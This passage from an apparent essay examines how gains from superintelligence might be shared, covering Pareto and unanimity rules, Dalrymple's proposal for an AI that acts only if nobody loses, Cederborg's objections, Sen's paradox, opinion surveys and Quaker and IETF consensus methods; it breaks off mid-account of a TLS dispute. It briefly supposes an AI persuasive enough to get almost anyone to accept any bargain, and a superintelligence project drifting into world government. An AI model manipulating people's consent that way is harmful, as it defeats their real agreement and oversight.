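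Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), reply that first allocations need not be final. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither of their companies dominates its world market today. Trade moves resources to whoever can make the most of them, and an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent a substitute. Governments can also break up a company that becomes too powerful, as happened to Rockefeller's Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib fear that collective ownership would weaken the incentive to use resources, and that dividing resources into tiny parcels would let individual owners hold out for a high price.

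Goldstein and Salib's argument is stronger on how people will use resources than on who will be rich. Someone who sells a star system receives its price, and when smoking was the default, the smokers in the railway carriage could likewise charge for clean air. They describe a future of nearly costless bargaining in which the question is largely "who starts with what". Rockefeller became richer after the break-up of Standard Oil because his shares in the successor companies rose in value.

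A single fund could also manage the resources and issue one share to each person, which would make ownership equal without dividing the resources into tiny parcels. But ownership might not stay equal if people could sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to investors who built up large holdings.

MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse also worry that if two owners each want as many resources as possible, value every unit equally and do not mind waiting, neither gains by trading one unit for another. Goldstein and Salib answer that the owners can still specialise. One might study propulsion while the other studies computing. Suppose that two civilisations own resources worth 90 and 10, and that sharing their research makes everything 20% more useful. They then have 108 and 12, and the ratio is still nine to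 one. If the poorer civilisation can bargain for half of the gain, they have 100 and 20, and the ratio falls to five to one. Trade can therefore reduce inequality, but only if the poorer side has something the richer side needs.

### Taxing the owners or joining them

Goldstein and Salib's better argument is about democratic taxation. They argue that voters who lose their jobs will not choose to starve, and that if one private company owned all the AI labour, a majority could tax it heavily or take it over. The government could spend the money in ways that spread ownership of AI more widely. But under a unanimity rule, the company's owners could veto both the tax and the takeover, so this argument depends on majority rule and does not support requiring everyone's consent.

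National elections also help mainly the people who can vote in them. American voters can tax Anthropic's profits wherever its customers live, but voters in Kenya cannot. Trammell and Patel therefore favour a worldwide tax on capital that rises with a person's wealth, though they admit it would be hard to enforce. If one country raises its tax, investors can put all their new money elsewhere. At a 5% return, the lower-tax country would hold twice as much of their capital as the other after about a decade, and at a 100% return after less than a year. A single country that refuses to join could therefore undermine the tax for the rest, which gives it something close to a veto.

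If machines also did the work of soldiers, rulers would have less reason to fear a revolt. Goldstein and Salib reply that cheap new weapons might make citizens harder to ignore. Trammell and Patel observe that people who are no longer needed for production may still be able to cause destruction. Even if both points are true, a fair share that depends on people's ability to release a virus resembles the protection money in Buchanan's social contract.

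Bostrom proposes to let more people become owners through open global investment, a model in which one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. Each foreign country's holding might be limited to, for example, 20%, and votes could go mainly to investors from countries that accept common safety rules. Since rivals would share the profits, they would have less reason to race or to sabotage the leader. In a preface, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo partly resembles.

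Bostrom compares open investment with an American government project in which every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. Ownership of that project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, because nearly 96% of the world's people would have no stake. Worldwide ownership of shares has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so he concludes that open investment would be somewhat more equal. The comparison holds for profits if people own AI companies in the same proportions as other companies. It is less convincing for control, given the voting rules at Anthropic.

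The proposal would also restrict democratic taxation. Bostrom would keep ordinary taxes, but he wants governments to promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it. He would also spread its data centres across several countries so that no government could easily seize them. The promises would reassure investors, but if the company came to own most of the economy, they would make it harder for a majority to impose the taxes that Goldstein and Salib rely on. Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence and expects that governance may need to change fundamentally once it arrives, but by then shareholders could cite years of promises against any change.

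### Agreeing before the gains arrive

Eric Drexler, a writer on future technology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that the prospect of enormous gains makes agreement easier. Suppose two countries each have half of today's resources, and each tenfold increase in resources is worth one point to them. Either country can accept an equal split of the future total or try to take 90% of it. A country that tries and fails ends up with only what it has today.

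| | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an equal split | 0.18 points | 3.00 points |
| Value of taking 90% | 0.43 points | 3.26 points |
| Risk of failure at which trying stops being worthwhile | 59% | 8% |

A country more than doubles its benefit by taking 90% when growth is modest, which may justify a considerable risk, but when growth is enormous, taking 90% adds less than a tenth to what the country can have by sharing. The case for sharing is stronger still if trying to take 90% could start a war that leaves both sides worse off than today.

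The argument depends on when people decide. The extra 0.26 points are the same in both columns and look small only beside a gain of three points. Once the gains have arrived, a country with 90% would lose those 0.26 points by moving to an equal split and get nothing in return. Drexler accepts that his argument requires people to treat the whole expansion as a single choice, made from their present position. It is therefore a reason to agree early, but it gives little reason to expect that owners will consent to share later.

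A country's willingness to share also depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. Drexler asks readers to imagine rivalry and possibly war. A country that expects to win the race safely would see refusal as a much better option, and so has less reason to share. Writers in this debate disagree about what would happen without an agreement, as well as about the remedy.

| Writer | What they expect without new arrangements | What they propose |
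|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Whoever reaches resources first keeps them | Delay, temporary rules and a deliberate choice of how to divide them |
| Goldstein and Salib | Markets and elected governments continue to adapt | Keep both and update them for AI |
| Bostrom | Private companies lead, with a risk of nationalisation | Wider share ownership and protection for investors |
| Trammell and Patel | Almost everything goes to the richest and most patient owners | A worldwide progressive tax on capital |
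| Drexler | Rivals fight over resources they wrongly think are scarce | Agreement on sharing before the expansion |

### What abundance can't share out

Abundance could solve much of the problem of income. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. With that much wealth, whether the rich give anything matters more than how much they give. A state with an astronomical income could end poverty by giving away 0.1% of it, and giving ten times as much might make little further difference.

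Power over other people is different, because the votes in a company always add up to 100%, however valuable it becomes. If seven people have 50.1% of Anthropic's votes, everyone else can have at most 49.9%. Rank works the same way, because only one person can be the richest or own the most beautiful beach. If people cared only about their share of power, every possible distribution would be in the Pareto set, and a unanimity rule could never change who was in charge.

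Money can sometimes buy power, but abundance may make this harder, because someone who already has everything money can buy has little reason to sell. Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem even when resources are plentiful. Bostrom accepts that no amount of wealth can satisfy everyone's wish to be ahead of others.

Power over one's own life is easier to share. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. A guaranteed set of rights could therefore appeal to nearly everyone who is unsure of ending up among the most powerful. Sharing power more widely may also help people co-operate. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that people who each care a little about some common good would all gain by agreeing to fund it, and that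 such gains are more common when power is fairly widely spread.

Control of superintelligence could leave little room for such bargains. MacAskill argues that a project that developed it might gradually become something like a world government, because its board would decide whose instructions the system followed. Large dividends would not protect outsiders, because the board could stop paying them.

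### Would this be a legitimate place to start?

Company shares are far easier to justify than slave ownership was under Nozick's test, which depends on how people got what they own. Founders built the companies, and investors bought most of the shares in voluntary deals. Some past wrongs still matter under the test. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books, and some of the money invested in AI comes from older fortunes with worse origins. Future deals may also be less voluntary than they look. Bostrom and colleagues warn that an AI might become persuasive enough to get almost anyone to accept almost any bargain, and suggest that consent should perhaps count only if the person had a capable AI adviser.

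First claims in space are harder to defend. Nozick's proviso compares how people fare with how they would fare if the resource had stayed open to all. Even if an owner took most of the sun's energy and left nobody worse off than before, latecomers could lose a great deal by that standard. The owner would have to leave enough for them or compensate them.

Gauthier's test removes whatever people gained by making others worse off, which may include gains from putting others at risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could destroy humanity, its developers expose her to that danger without asking her. Bostrom and colleagues argue that she should therefore share in the benefits if all goes well. On this view, a universal payment is partly compensation that the owners already owe, and they have no right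 to veto it.

Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people would want much more than a payment to those put at risk. People today really are ignorant of some of their prospects. Nobody can be sure which country or company will gain most, and many people might now accept insurance that they would refuse later. But the seven people who control Anthropic know more about their prospects than the girl in Azerbaijan knows about hers, just as Buchanan's landlord knows more than his tenants.

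Sunstein's point about neutrality also applies to AI companies, which depend on courts, patents, export controls and public money, and to claims on asteroids, which are worth little until governments recognise them. MacAskill describes American policy on private extraction in space as very permissive. Governments that keep this policy are choosing how space resources are allocated, even if they never vote on it.

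Under these tests, owners have a reasonable claim to much of what they have earned so far, but not to everything that AI might later bring them, and even less to permanent control over other people. Wicksell wanted a society to correct unjust holdings before giving their owners a veto. Owners may one day need neither workers nor soldiers, so governments have a stronger reason than Wicksell had to make that correction early.

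## An AI allowed to act only if everyone gains

An AI could be built from the start with a duty to everyone, in case its owners later refuse to share its benefits. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, has proposed an AI whose plans would leave nobody worse off than in a world without superintelligence. This would protect people whom the AI's owners, or a majority of voters, might otherwise sacrifice. But Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals such an AI could safely have, argues that two people with opposed moral convictions are enough to rule out every plan.

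### Dalrymple's proposal

In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, posted in August 2023, Dalrymple describes a superintelligent AI that runs on a sealed computer system. People give it a formal model of the world, a limited task such as supplying clean water, and a definition of the catastrophes it must avoid. The AI returns a plan with a proof that the plan will very probably accomplish the task and avoid those catastrophes, and a simpler program checks the proof. Each plan runs for a limited time, so people can regularly change course. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* still uses the problems on Dalrymple's list to classify research.

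The last problem on the list is how to choose plans fairly. Dalrymple thinks there is an ethical duty to propose plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He wants the plans to improve things both by people's own standards and by a more impersonal measure of well-being. The people involved would submit their own models and goals, and the system would look for a *Nash bargaining solution*, the option with the largest product of everyone's gains, measured from what each would get if bargaining failed.

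If bargaining fails, a randomly chosen person decides. Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and each one's favourite plan is worth 10 to that person and 1 to the other. The lottery is then worth 5.5 to each on average, so both should prefer a compromise worth 8 to each. The lottery also gives small groups some bargaining power, because a majority can't safely ignore people who might win. Under majority rule, 51% of people could ignore the other 49%.

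### Bargaining power for people who wish harm

The same lottery caused a serious fault in *coherent extrapolated volition*, an earlier proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to build an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In one version, each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will settle any vote. Yudkowsky took this parliament from Bostrom, who had designed it for one person torn between several moral theories. The fault appears when the delegates represent people, because people sometimes demand that other people suffer, which moral theories rarely require of each other.

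Cederborg noticed that the lottery gives such people extra power. Yudkowsky later explained the fault with an example in which 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. In the table, the other 99% all want the same heaven, and a world without superintelligence counts as zero.

| Who wins the lottery | Chance | Value to an ordinary person | Value if the winner may not make anybody worse off |
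|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who wants heaven | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody who wants hell | 1% | −100 | At least 0 |
| Average | | −0.01 | At least 0.99 |

If the winner can do anything, the lottery is worth slightly less than nothing to ordinary people. They would be better off giving the 1% all the resources in the universe in return for being left as they are. With a worse threat, an even smaller group could demand this. If hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, one person in a thousand could take everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from such a lottery.

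When Cederborg raised the same problem with Dalrymple's proposal, Dalrymple replied that the winner could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Torturing heretics would not qualify, because it would leave them worse off. Ordinary people could then expect almost the full value of heaven from the lottery (last column of the table), and would have no reason to give anything up for protection.

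### Why no plan might pass

Cederborg then argued that this limit would leave the winner with nothing to choose from. His argument needs only two people, whom he calls Bob and Dave:

1. A plan passes only if nobody considers it worse than having no superintelligence.
2. Bob believes that an AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and that an AI which neglects this duty is unethical.
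3. Bob would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, whatever it offered him.
4. Dave is a heretic in Bob's eyes, and would rather have no superintelligence than one that punishes him.
5. Any superintelligence will either punish Dave or leave him unpunished.

If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than in the baseline, and if it doesn't, Bob is worse off by his own standards. No plan satisfies both men, so the AI isn't allowed even to cure a disease they both have.

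Cederborg builds Bob's morality from common attitudes, such as that wrongdoers deserve punishment, that it matters who is in charge and that power brings duties. For example, many people would condemn an armed police officer who did nothing during a shooting. Bob need not hate Dave or enjoy his suffering. Cederborg claims only that somebody among billions of people will hold Bob's combination of views, not that it is common.

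Bob and Dave both prefer a world without superintelligence to the alternatives, but an AI that the rule keeps idle does not give them that world, because another developer can build an AI that doesn't follow the rule. The veto would then preserve a default that keeps changing, as it did in the talks on autonomous weapons.

### Bargaining, reflection and redesign

In a 2025 exchange on the online forum LessWrong, another member pointed out that people who disapprove of each other already trade. Suppose that nine heretics and a fanatic can share twenty cakes. The fanatic gains 1 from each cake he gets and loses 1 for each cake a heretic gets. If he takes eleven and the heretics get one each, he is better off by 2 and each heretic by 1. A deal is possible even if he loses 10 for each cake the heretics get. He could take nineteen, leave them one to share, and come out 9 ahead.

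Two people who resent each other's gains are harder to satisfy. If each loses 2 whenever the other gains 1, no way of sharing new cakes benefits both. They could both gain only by agreeing to destroy cakes they already have. Such spite may not be rare. The forum member cited a survey in which over 20% of people said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two.

Cederborg answered that Bob would not give up his objection in exchange for anything. The abundance that Drexler describes can win agreement only from people who would accept something in return, so it would not win Bob's, however many cakes the AI offered him.

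Another reply was that Bob might change his mind if he knew more and thought for longer. He already lives in a world where heretics go unpunished, and he tolerates trade that benefits them. But even the forum member gave reflection only about a 20% chance of removing such beliefs. Cederborg answered that Bob's objection is a value, not a mistaken belief that new facts could correct. Everyone like Bob would also have to change, because one remaining objector is enough to block the AI. A method of reflection certain to remove this value from everybody would have to rewrite some people's morals in a way they would find horrifying, which is hard to describe as finding out what they want.

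The forum member also suggested designing the AI to avoid what Bob objects to. For instance, it could create a successor that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to, or many AIs of roughly human ability, none of which would decide the fate of the world. Cederborg thought Bob would still object to both, because he would see creating an AI that cannot punish as another way of letting heretics go, and filling the world with lesser AIs as deciding the world's fate.

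The forum member then accepted Cederborg's argument for a baseline without superintelligence and proposed a different one, in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob could no longer object to a plan because it involved an unethical AI, since the baseline would contain one too. Cederborg imagined a variant of Bob who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. This Bob accepts the new baseline, but thinks the AI becomes an unethical ruler as soon as it does anything while sparing Dave.

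The forum member found this variant less convincing than the original Bob. The argument still works if such a person exists, but each change to the baseline requires an objector with more unusual views. It therefore depends on how many people the AI must satisfy and how much their views differ.

### The prude and the lewd reader

Economists studied a similar conflict long before anyone proposed such an AI. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) starts by arguing that society should leave people free to make certain personal choices, such as the colour of their walls or whether they sleep on their back, even if a "nosey" majority disagrees.

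His best-known example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. In Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), Prude wants nobody to read it but would rather read it himself than see Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it but would rather make Prude read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
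| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, and Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If society respects both decisions, it must rank Lewd reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above Prude reading. But both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading. If society also respects that shared preference, its ranking becomes circular, with every outcome ranked below another.

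Sen proved that this problem is general. If people may have any preferences, no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people decide one private matter each. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's theorem to people who train language models by rating their answers, and notes that the theorem needs fewer assumptions than Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

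A strict Pareto rule avoids the circle by measuring changes from a baseline, but its results are odd. If nobody is reading the book, Prude can stop Lewd from reading it in private. If Lewd is reading it, the rule lets someone take it from him and give it to Prude, who would prefer that nobody read it.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people may be willing to waive their rights. Lewd could give up the book if Prude promised to read it, although somebody would then have to check that Prude read it. According to the philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla, Chung (2019) proved that rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle under more sophisticated assumptions.

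Private rights also suit some decisions better than others. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) points out that Sen's condition is sensible for choosing wallpaper, but that for state surveillance it would make at least two people dictators over some part of the policy. Deciding whether to let a superintelligence act is much more like deciding on surveillance, since nobody can choose it for themselves alone.

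### Leaving some preferences out

Bob, Prude and Lewd all have *other-regarding preferences*, preferences about how other people live or are treated. In the 1970s the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that counting such preferences gives some people more than their fair share of influence, and the economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. The forum member similarly suggested that an AI should ignore any wish for somebody else to be less happy.

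If the AI counted only what happened to each person, Bob would lose nothing when Dave went free, and a plan to cure their disease could pass. Dalrymple's impersonal measure of well-being would give the same result if it were the only test.

But ignoring all preferences about other people would exclude kindness as well as malice. A British taxpayer who valued an enslaved woman's freedom at £25 and paid £25 for it would appear only to have lost £25.

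Excluding only malicious preferences requires somebody to decide which ones are malicious, and Bob would say that he wants justice. Cederborg also gives an example without hostility, in which Intef and Ahmose follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once used the stones of a ruined temple to build a newer one, which later fell down too. Intef believes that any AI able to rebuild the older temple with those stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer temple. Each considers an AI that fails in this duty worse than no AI. The AI could easily meet either demand, but it can't meet both because they require the same stones.

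An AI could act despite Intef and Ahmose only if it ignored a sincere religious belief of at least one of them. The more such beliefs its designers tell it to ignore, the more the designers decide what counts as a loss. Any Pareto test that an observer applies carries this danger.

Some theorists avoid the paradox by assuming that people do not hold the combinations of preferences that produce it. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds that a version of the paradox also affects the republican idea of freedom, on which people are free if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. He argues that such assumptions do not easily avoid this version.

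Cederborg's own remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences *about that person* the AI adopts. Bob may still want the AI to punish Dave, but Dave has a say in whether the AI adopts that preference. In Cederborg's example, everyone agrees about everything except that Dave likes to crack his knuckles. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave so that he no longer liked doing it, while an AI with Cederborg's safeguard would leave him alone.

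The safeguard would also settle the dispute over the book. If Prude rejects Lewd's wish that Prude read it, and Lewd rejects Prude's wish that Lewd not read it, the AI is left with what each man wants for himself, so Lewd reads the book. This protects each man's private choice but gives up a Pareto improvement, because both would have preferred that Prude read it instead.

Cederborg says the safeguard is necessary but not sufficient, and that he has not fully specified it. One difficulty is that people may deserve only a limited say over some preferences about them. For example, a murderer should not be able to make the AI ignore other people's wish to keep him in prison. Another difficulty is that Bob can describe his objection as being about the AI's character rather than about Dave. The safeguard also does not resolve the case of Intef and Ahmose, because their demands are about stones,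 over which no one has a special say.

### How many people object whatever the benefits?

Surveys suggest that many people would say they object to new technologies absolutely. For *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) asked 1,022 Americans, matched to the US population in age, gender and income, about genetically engineering plants and animals. They kept 803 after removing those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers. Of these, 515 (64%) were opposed, and 366 of the opponents (71%) agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

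A follow-up survey of 1,599 people in three countries found even more absolute opposition. Inbar, Scott and Rozin report in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* that 93.1% of opponents in France and 87.4% in Germany would prohibit such food regardless of its risks and benefits. The figures in the table come from a talk by Inbar and colleagues (2019) and are shares of all participants, not just opponents.

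| Country | Not opposed | Opposed, but not absolutely | Absolutely opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein disputed the American results in *No Absolutism Here* (2016). They called the survey answers "empty absolutism", arguing that people who call their opposition absolute are still responding to the harm they expect. They also argued that perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in these people's moral judgements as disgust did. Scott and colleagues rejected both the statistic and the conclusion.

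People may overstate how absolute their views are. In the same survey by Scott and colleagues, 72% of participants who gave consistent answers were absolutely opposed to fishing in a way that kills dolphins, but many of them would probably relent if the fishing prevented a famine. People can also change their minds. Inbar and colleagues found that arguments addressing people's moral concerns affected their opposition to genetically engineered food.

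The evidence on AI is similar. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants did not oppose using AI, but that most opponents would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. An earlier version of the paper found this pattern for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, three of the four uses it examined. In a later grading task, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less, even when using it would have benefited them. This shows that some people will give up a small gain on principle, but not that they would give up a large one, such as a cure for cancer.

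Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. The table shows how those surveyed responded to two opposite moral claims.

| Statement | Disagree | Neither | Somewhat agree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits | 49.5% | 24.0% | 13.1% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
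| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 43.8% | 29.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% | 3.9% |

About a quarter of Americans agree with each statement. The survey described AI broadly, with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recognise faces, so the answers do not show what people think of superintelligence. But one person who would rather have no superintelligence, whatever it offered, could empty the permitted set even if nobody were like Dave.

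Many other objections depend on how well AI works. Friis and Riley asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business. Participants accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations today, and in 58% if AI became better and cheaper than people. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured principled opposition to military AI in nine countries by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The questions did not vary the consequences, so someone who agreed might still change their mind if autonomous weapons turned out to save civilians.

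A strict Pareto rule could fail even if nearly all of this opposition were conditional. The 7.1% who strongly agreed that creating AI is wrong represent about 19 million American adults. If only one in a million of them objected absolutely, 19 people would still have a veto. The table shows the chance that nobody among 8.2 billion people objects absolutely, assuming people's views are independent of one another.

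| Share of people who object absolutely | Expected number of objectors | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | Practically zero |
| 1 in a billion | 8.2 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.82 | 44% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 92% |

If each of 8.2 billion people independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is (1 − 1/1,000,000,000) multiplied by itself 8.2 billion times, or about 0.0003. For an even chance that nobody objects, each person's chance of objecting must be below about one in 12 billion.

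People pick up convictions from their families and congregations, so their convictions are not independent. If absolute objectors always came in groups of a thousand, an average of one objector per billion people would give a 99% chance that there were none. But at one per million, still far below what the surveys suggest, the chance would again be about 0.03%.

Dalrymple's original wording, "as close as possible", could avoid this problem by letting the AI act when a few people object. The AI would then need a way to decide whose objections to set aside. If it sets aside Bob's, it can leave Dave alone, but if it sets aside Dave's, it may punish him. Cederborg also expects that if the rule excluded people who would refuse any offer, those only just willing to accept one would have the most power and would ask for control over how other people live. Letting people record an objection without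 blocking the plan, as Quaker meetings do, might work for Bob's objection, but Dave needs to be able to block a plan that punishes him.

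## Quaker meetings and internet engineers: consensus without an absolute veto

Some groups let members object without giving each member a veto. Quakers, whose religious movement began in England around 1650, have run their affairs without voting for over three hundred years. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, also rejects voting. Both can go ahead despite an objection once someone has judged that the group took the objection seriously.

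### A Quaker business meeting

The political scientist Michael Sheeran, a Jesuit priest, observed and interviewed Quakers in Philadelphia for his book *Beyond Majority Rule* (1983). According to Joseph Reagle's notes on the book, *Michael Sheeran* (2003), early Quakers met for worship to seek God's presence and for business to discern God's will. They gave the decisions they made together at business meetings extraordinary authority.

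British Quakers set out the procedure in *General counsel on church affairs*, a chapter of their book of discipline. The meeting starts in silence. The clerk, who chairs the meeting and writes its minutes, then introduces the business. People speak to the whole meeting rather than to one another, leave a pause after each contribution, and avoid repeating themselves. The book discourages lobbying and clever debating.

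Quaker meetings make decisions without voting. The clerk listens for the "sense of the meeting", the conclusion the members seem to be moving towards, and drafts a minute while the others wait in silence. The members can correct the draft, and it becomes their decision only when they accept it. They normally do this before they leave, a practice that Woodbrooke's *Who can make a good clerk?* traces to the late seventeenth century. New England Yearly Meeting, a regional Quaker body, explains that reading the minute back tests whether it captures the unity the members have found.

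A member who disagrees has several options, most of which Sheeran describes.

| What the dissenter does | What usually follows |
|---|---|
| Accepts the minute despite having doubts | The decision goes ahead |
| Stands aside, disagreeing but not wishing to stand in the way | The decision goes ahead |
| Asks the clerk to record their opposition | The decision goes ahead, though the others may hesitate |
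| Asks for more time | The clerk may leave the matter to a later meeting |
| Declares that they cannot unite with the proposal | The others usually wait or look for another proposal |

The last option comes close to a veto, but under the British book of discipline, members should be reluctant to block a minute that most of those present feel is right. Sheeran found that an objection from a "weighty" member, one whose judgement Quakers especially respect, could stop a decision that would have survived the same objection from a newcomer.

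New Zealand's Quakers hold that neither an individual nor a majority has authority (*Decision making*, quakers.nz). But somebody must decide whether a lone objector has seen something the others missed. The clerk judges this first, and the meeting confirms that judgement by accepting the minute or rejects it by asking for another.

### Eighty-eight years to give up slaves

In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and sent it to their local Quaker meeting. The local meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and passed it up, and it eventually reached the Yearly Meeting for the region around Philadelphia. The table shows how the Yearly Meeting's position on slavery changed.

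| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1688 | Declines to rule on the protest |
| 1696 | Advises members not to encourage the import of more slaves |
| 1754 | Publishes a letter urging members not to buy slaves |
| 1758 | Excludes members who buy or sell slaves from its business, and sends visitors to persuade slaveholders |
| 1776 | Tells local meetings to expel members who refuse to free their slaves |

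The visitors of 1758 included John Woolman, a tailor who had spent years travelling to visit slaveholders and asking each to reconsider. This patient persuasion is the best argument for the Quaker method. By 1776 most members agreed and the Yearly Meeting had renounced slaveholding, more than half a century before Parliament abolished it in the British colonies.

But waiting for unity harmed the enslaved, who had no say in the meeting. The method also didn't treat both sides equally. In 1738 Quakers expelled Benjamin Lay, who had publicly denounced slaveholding members, while the slaveholders stayed.

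Majority rule might not have been faster at first. The historian Jean Soderlund found in *Quakers and Slavery* (1985) that most of the Yearly Meeting's early leaders owned slaves, but that few did by the later 1750s. Once slaveholders were a minority among the leaders, the search for unity probably caused more of the delay. The Yearly Meeting eventually reached unity without every slaveholder's agreement, partly by persuading people and partly by expelling those it could not persuade.

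### Rough consensus

The IETF has no formal members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list, so nobody could draw up a list of voters. Its 1998 rules for working groups, RFC 2418, require only "rough consensus". Under these rules, 51% of a group is not enough and 99% is "better than rough". According to *How the IETF works*, the rules leave the group's chair to decide whether it has reached rough consensus.

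In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), Resnick (2014) argues that chairs should look at objections instead of percentages. Suppose a group must choose between two data formats. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, some people will say no, and the same will happen with format B. Resnick suggests asking whether anyone *cannot live with* format A, and why. This separates people who merely prefer something else from those who have found a serious fault.

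The group must then address each serious objection, but need not accommodate it. Suppose an engineer complains that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The others agree, but point out that they have already written a lot of code similar to X and that Y is untested. If the chair finds that the group has really considered the complaint and that most members still think X is worth its drawbacks, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the engineer still objects. The chair must be able to explain the decision, and the engineer can appeal it.

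Resnick also rejects agreement that people reach by trading objections. If two engineers each agree to stop objecting to the other's proposal, the standard keeps both faults. Buchanan and Tullock's theory, by contrast, treats a voluntary bargain as the best evidence that everybody gains. Resnick's view suits engineering, because a faulty protocol will fail no matter who has agreed to it. It is less suited to a dispute over how to share a tax, where a payment may remove the only ground for complaint.

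At in-person meetings, a chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum shows roughly how much support each side has without producing a number that people could mistake for a result. The chair should use it only to decide where to begin the discussion. If the hum favours format A, for example, the chair can start by asking those who oppose A what is wrong with it.

Some participants thought Resnick was changing the rules, not just explaining them. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objects that an early version offered "fundamental enhancements" to existing practice, and quotes the older rule that a group's "dominant view" should prevail. Resnick acknowledges the change, and the final document is not binding.

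### A hundred to five, and five to a hundred

Resnick uses two examples to show how rough consensus differs from voting. In one, about a hundred people support a new protocol, and a few warn that the protocol will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down. Nobody answers them. The group does not have even rough consensus, because it has ignored a serious problem.

In the other example, half a dozen experts write a protocol and one of them wants a more elegant algorithm that runs especially well on the hardware he uses. The other five reply that the existing algorithm is widely used, works well enough and carries less risk. The objector then recruits a hundred people, most of them colleagues who have never taken part, to post messages in favour of his algorithm. They have no new information when the chair asks for it, so the chair can declare rough consensus for keeping the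 existing algorithm.

Under simple majority rule, each case would go the other way. Majority rule treats all voters alike, so it cannot give more weight to those who have a better reason. Resnick's method counts an argument once, even if a hundred people repeat it, so recruiting supporters who have nothing to add does not help. The result also depends on whether the chair is able and willing to recognise a good argument.

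### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

A dispute in 2025 and 2026 tested both. Web browsers use a protocol called TLS to agree on a secret key with each website. A large quantum computer could break the older methods, so engineers are adding a newer one called ML-KEM. A *hybrid* exchange combines an old method with a new one, so an attacker must break both to read the messages. A *pure* exchange uses ML-KEM alone.

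The IETF's TLS group agreed to recommend a hybrid. The dispute was only about whether also to publish a document describing the pure version, without recommending it, as Huitema (2026) emphasises in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*. Supporters wanted a stable reference for organisations that must follow US government standards, and argued that using one method is simpler than combining two. Opponents, led by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, replied that a hybrid adds very little overhead and protects people if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM.

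In April 2025 the chairs declared rough consensus to take up the document, and Bernstein appealed. The steering group that oversees the IETF's work denied a complaint he made in August and told him to resubmit it in the required form, as IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) records. After another complaint, the steering group asked one of its members, Paul Wouters, to examine the chairs' decision.

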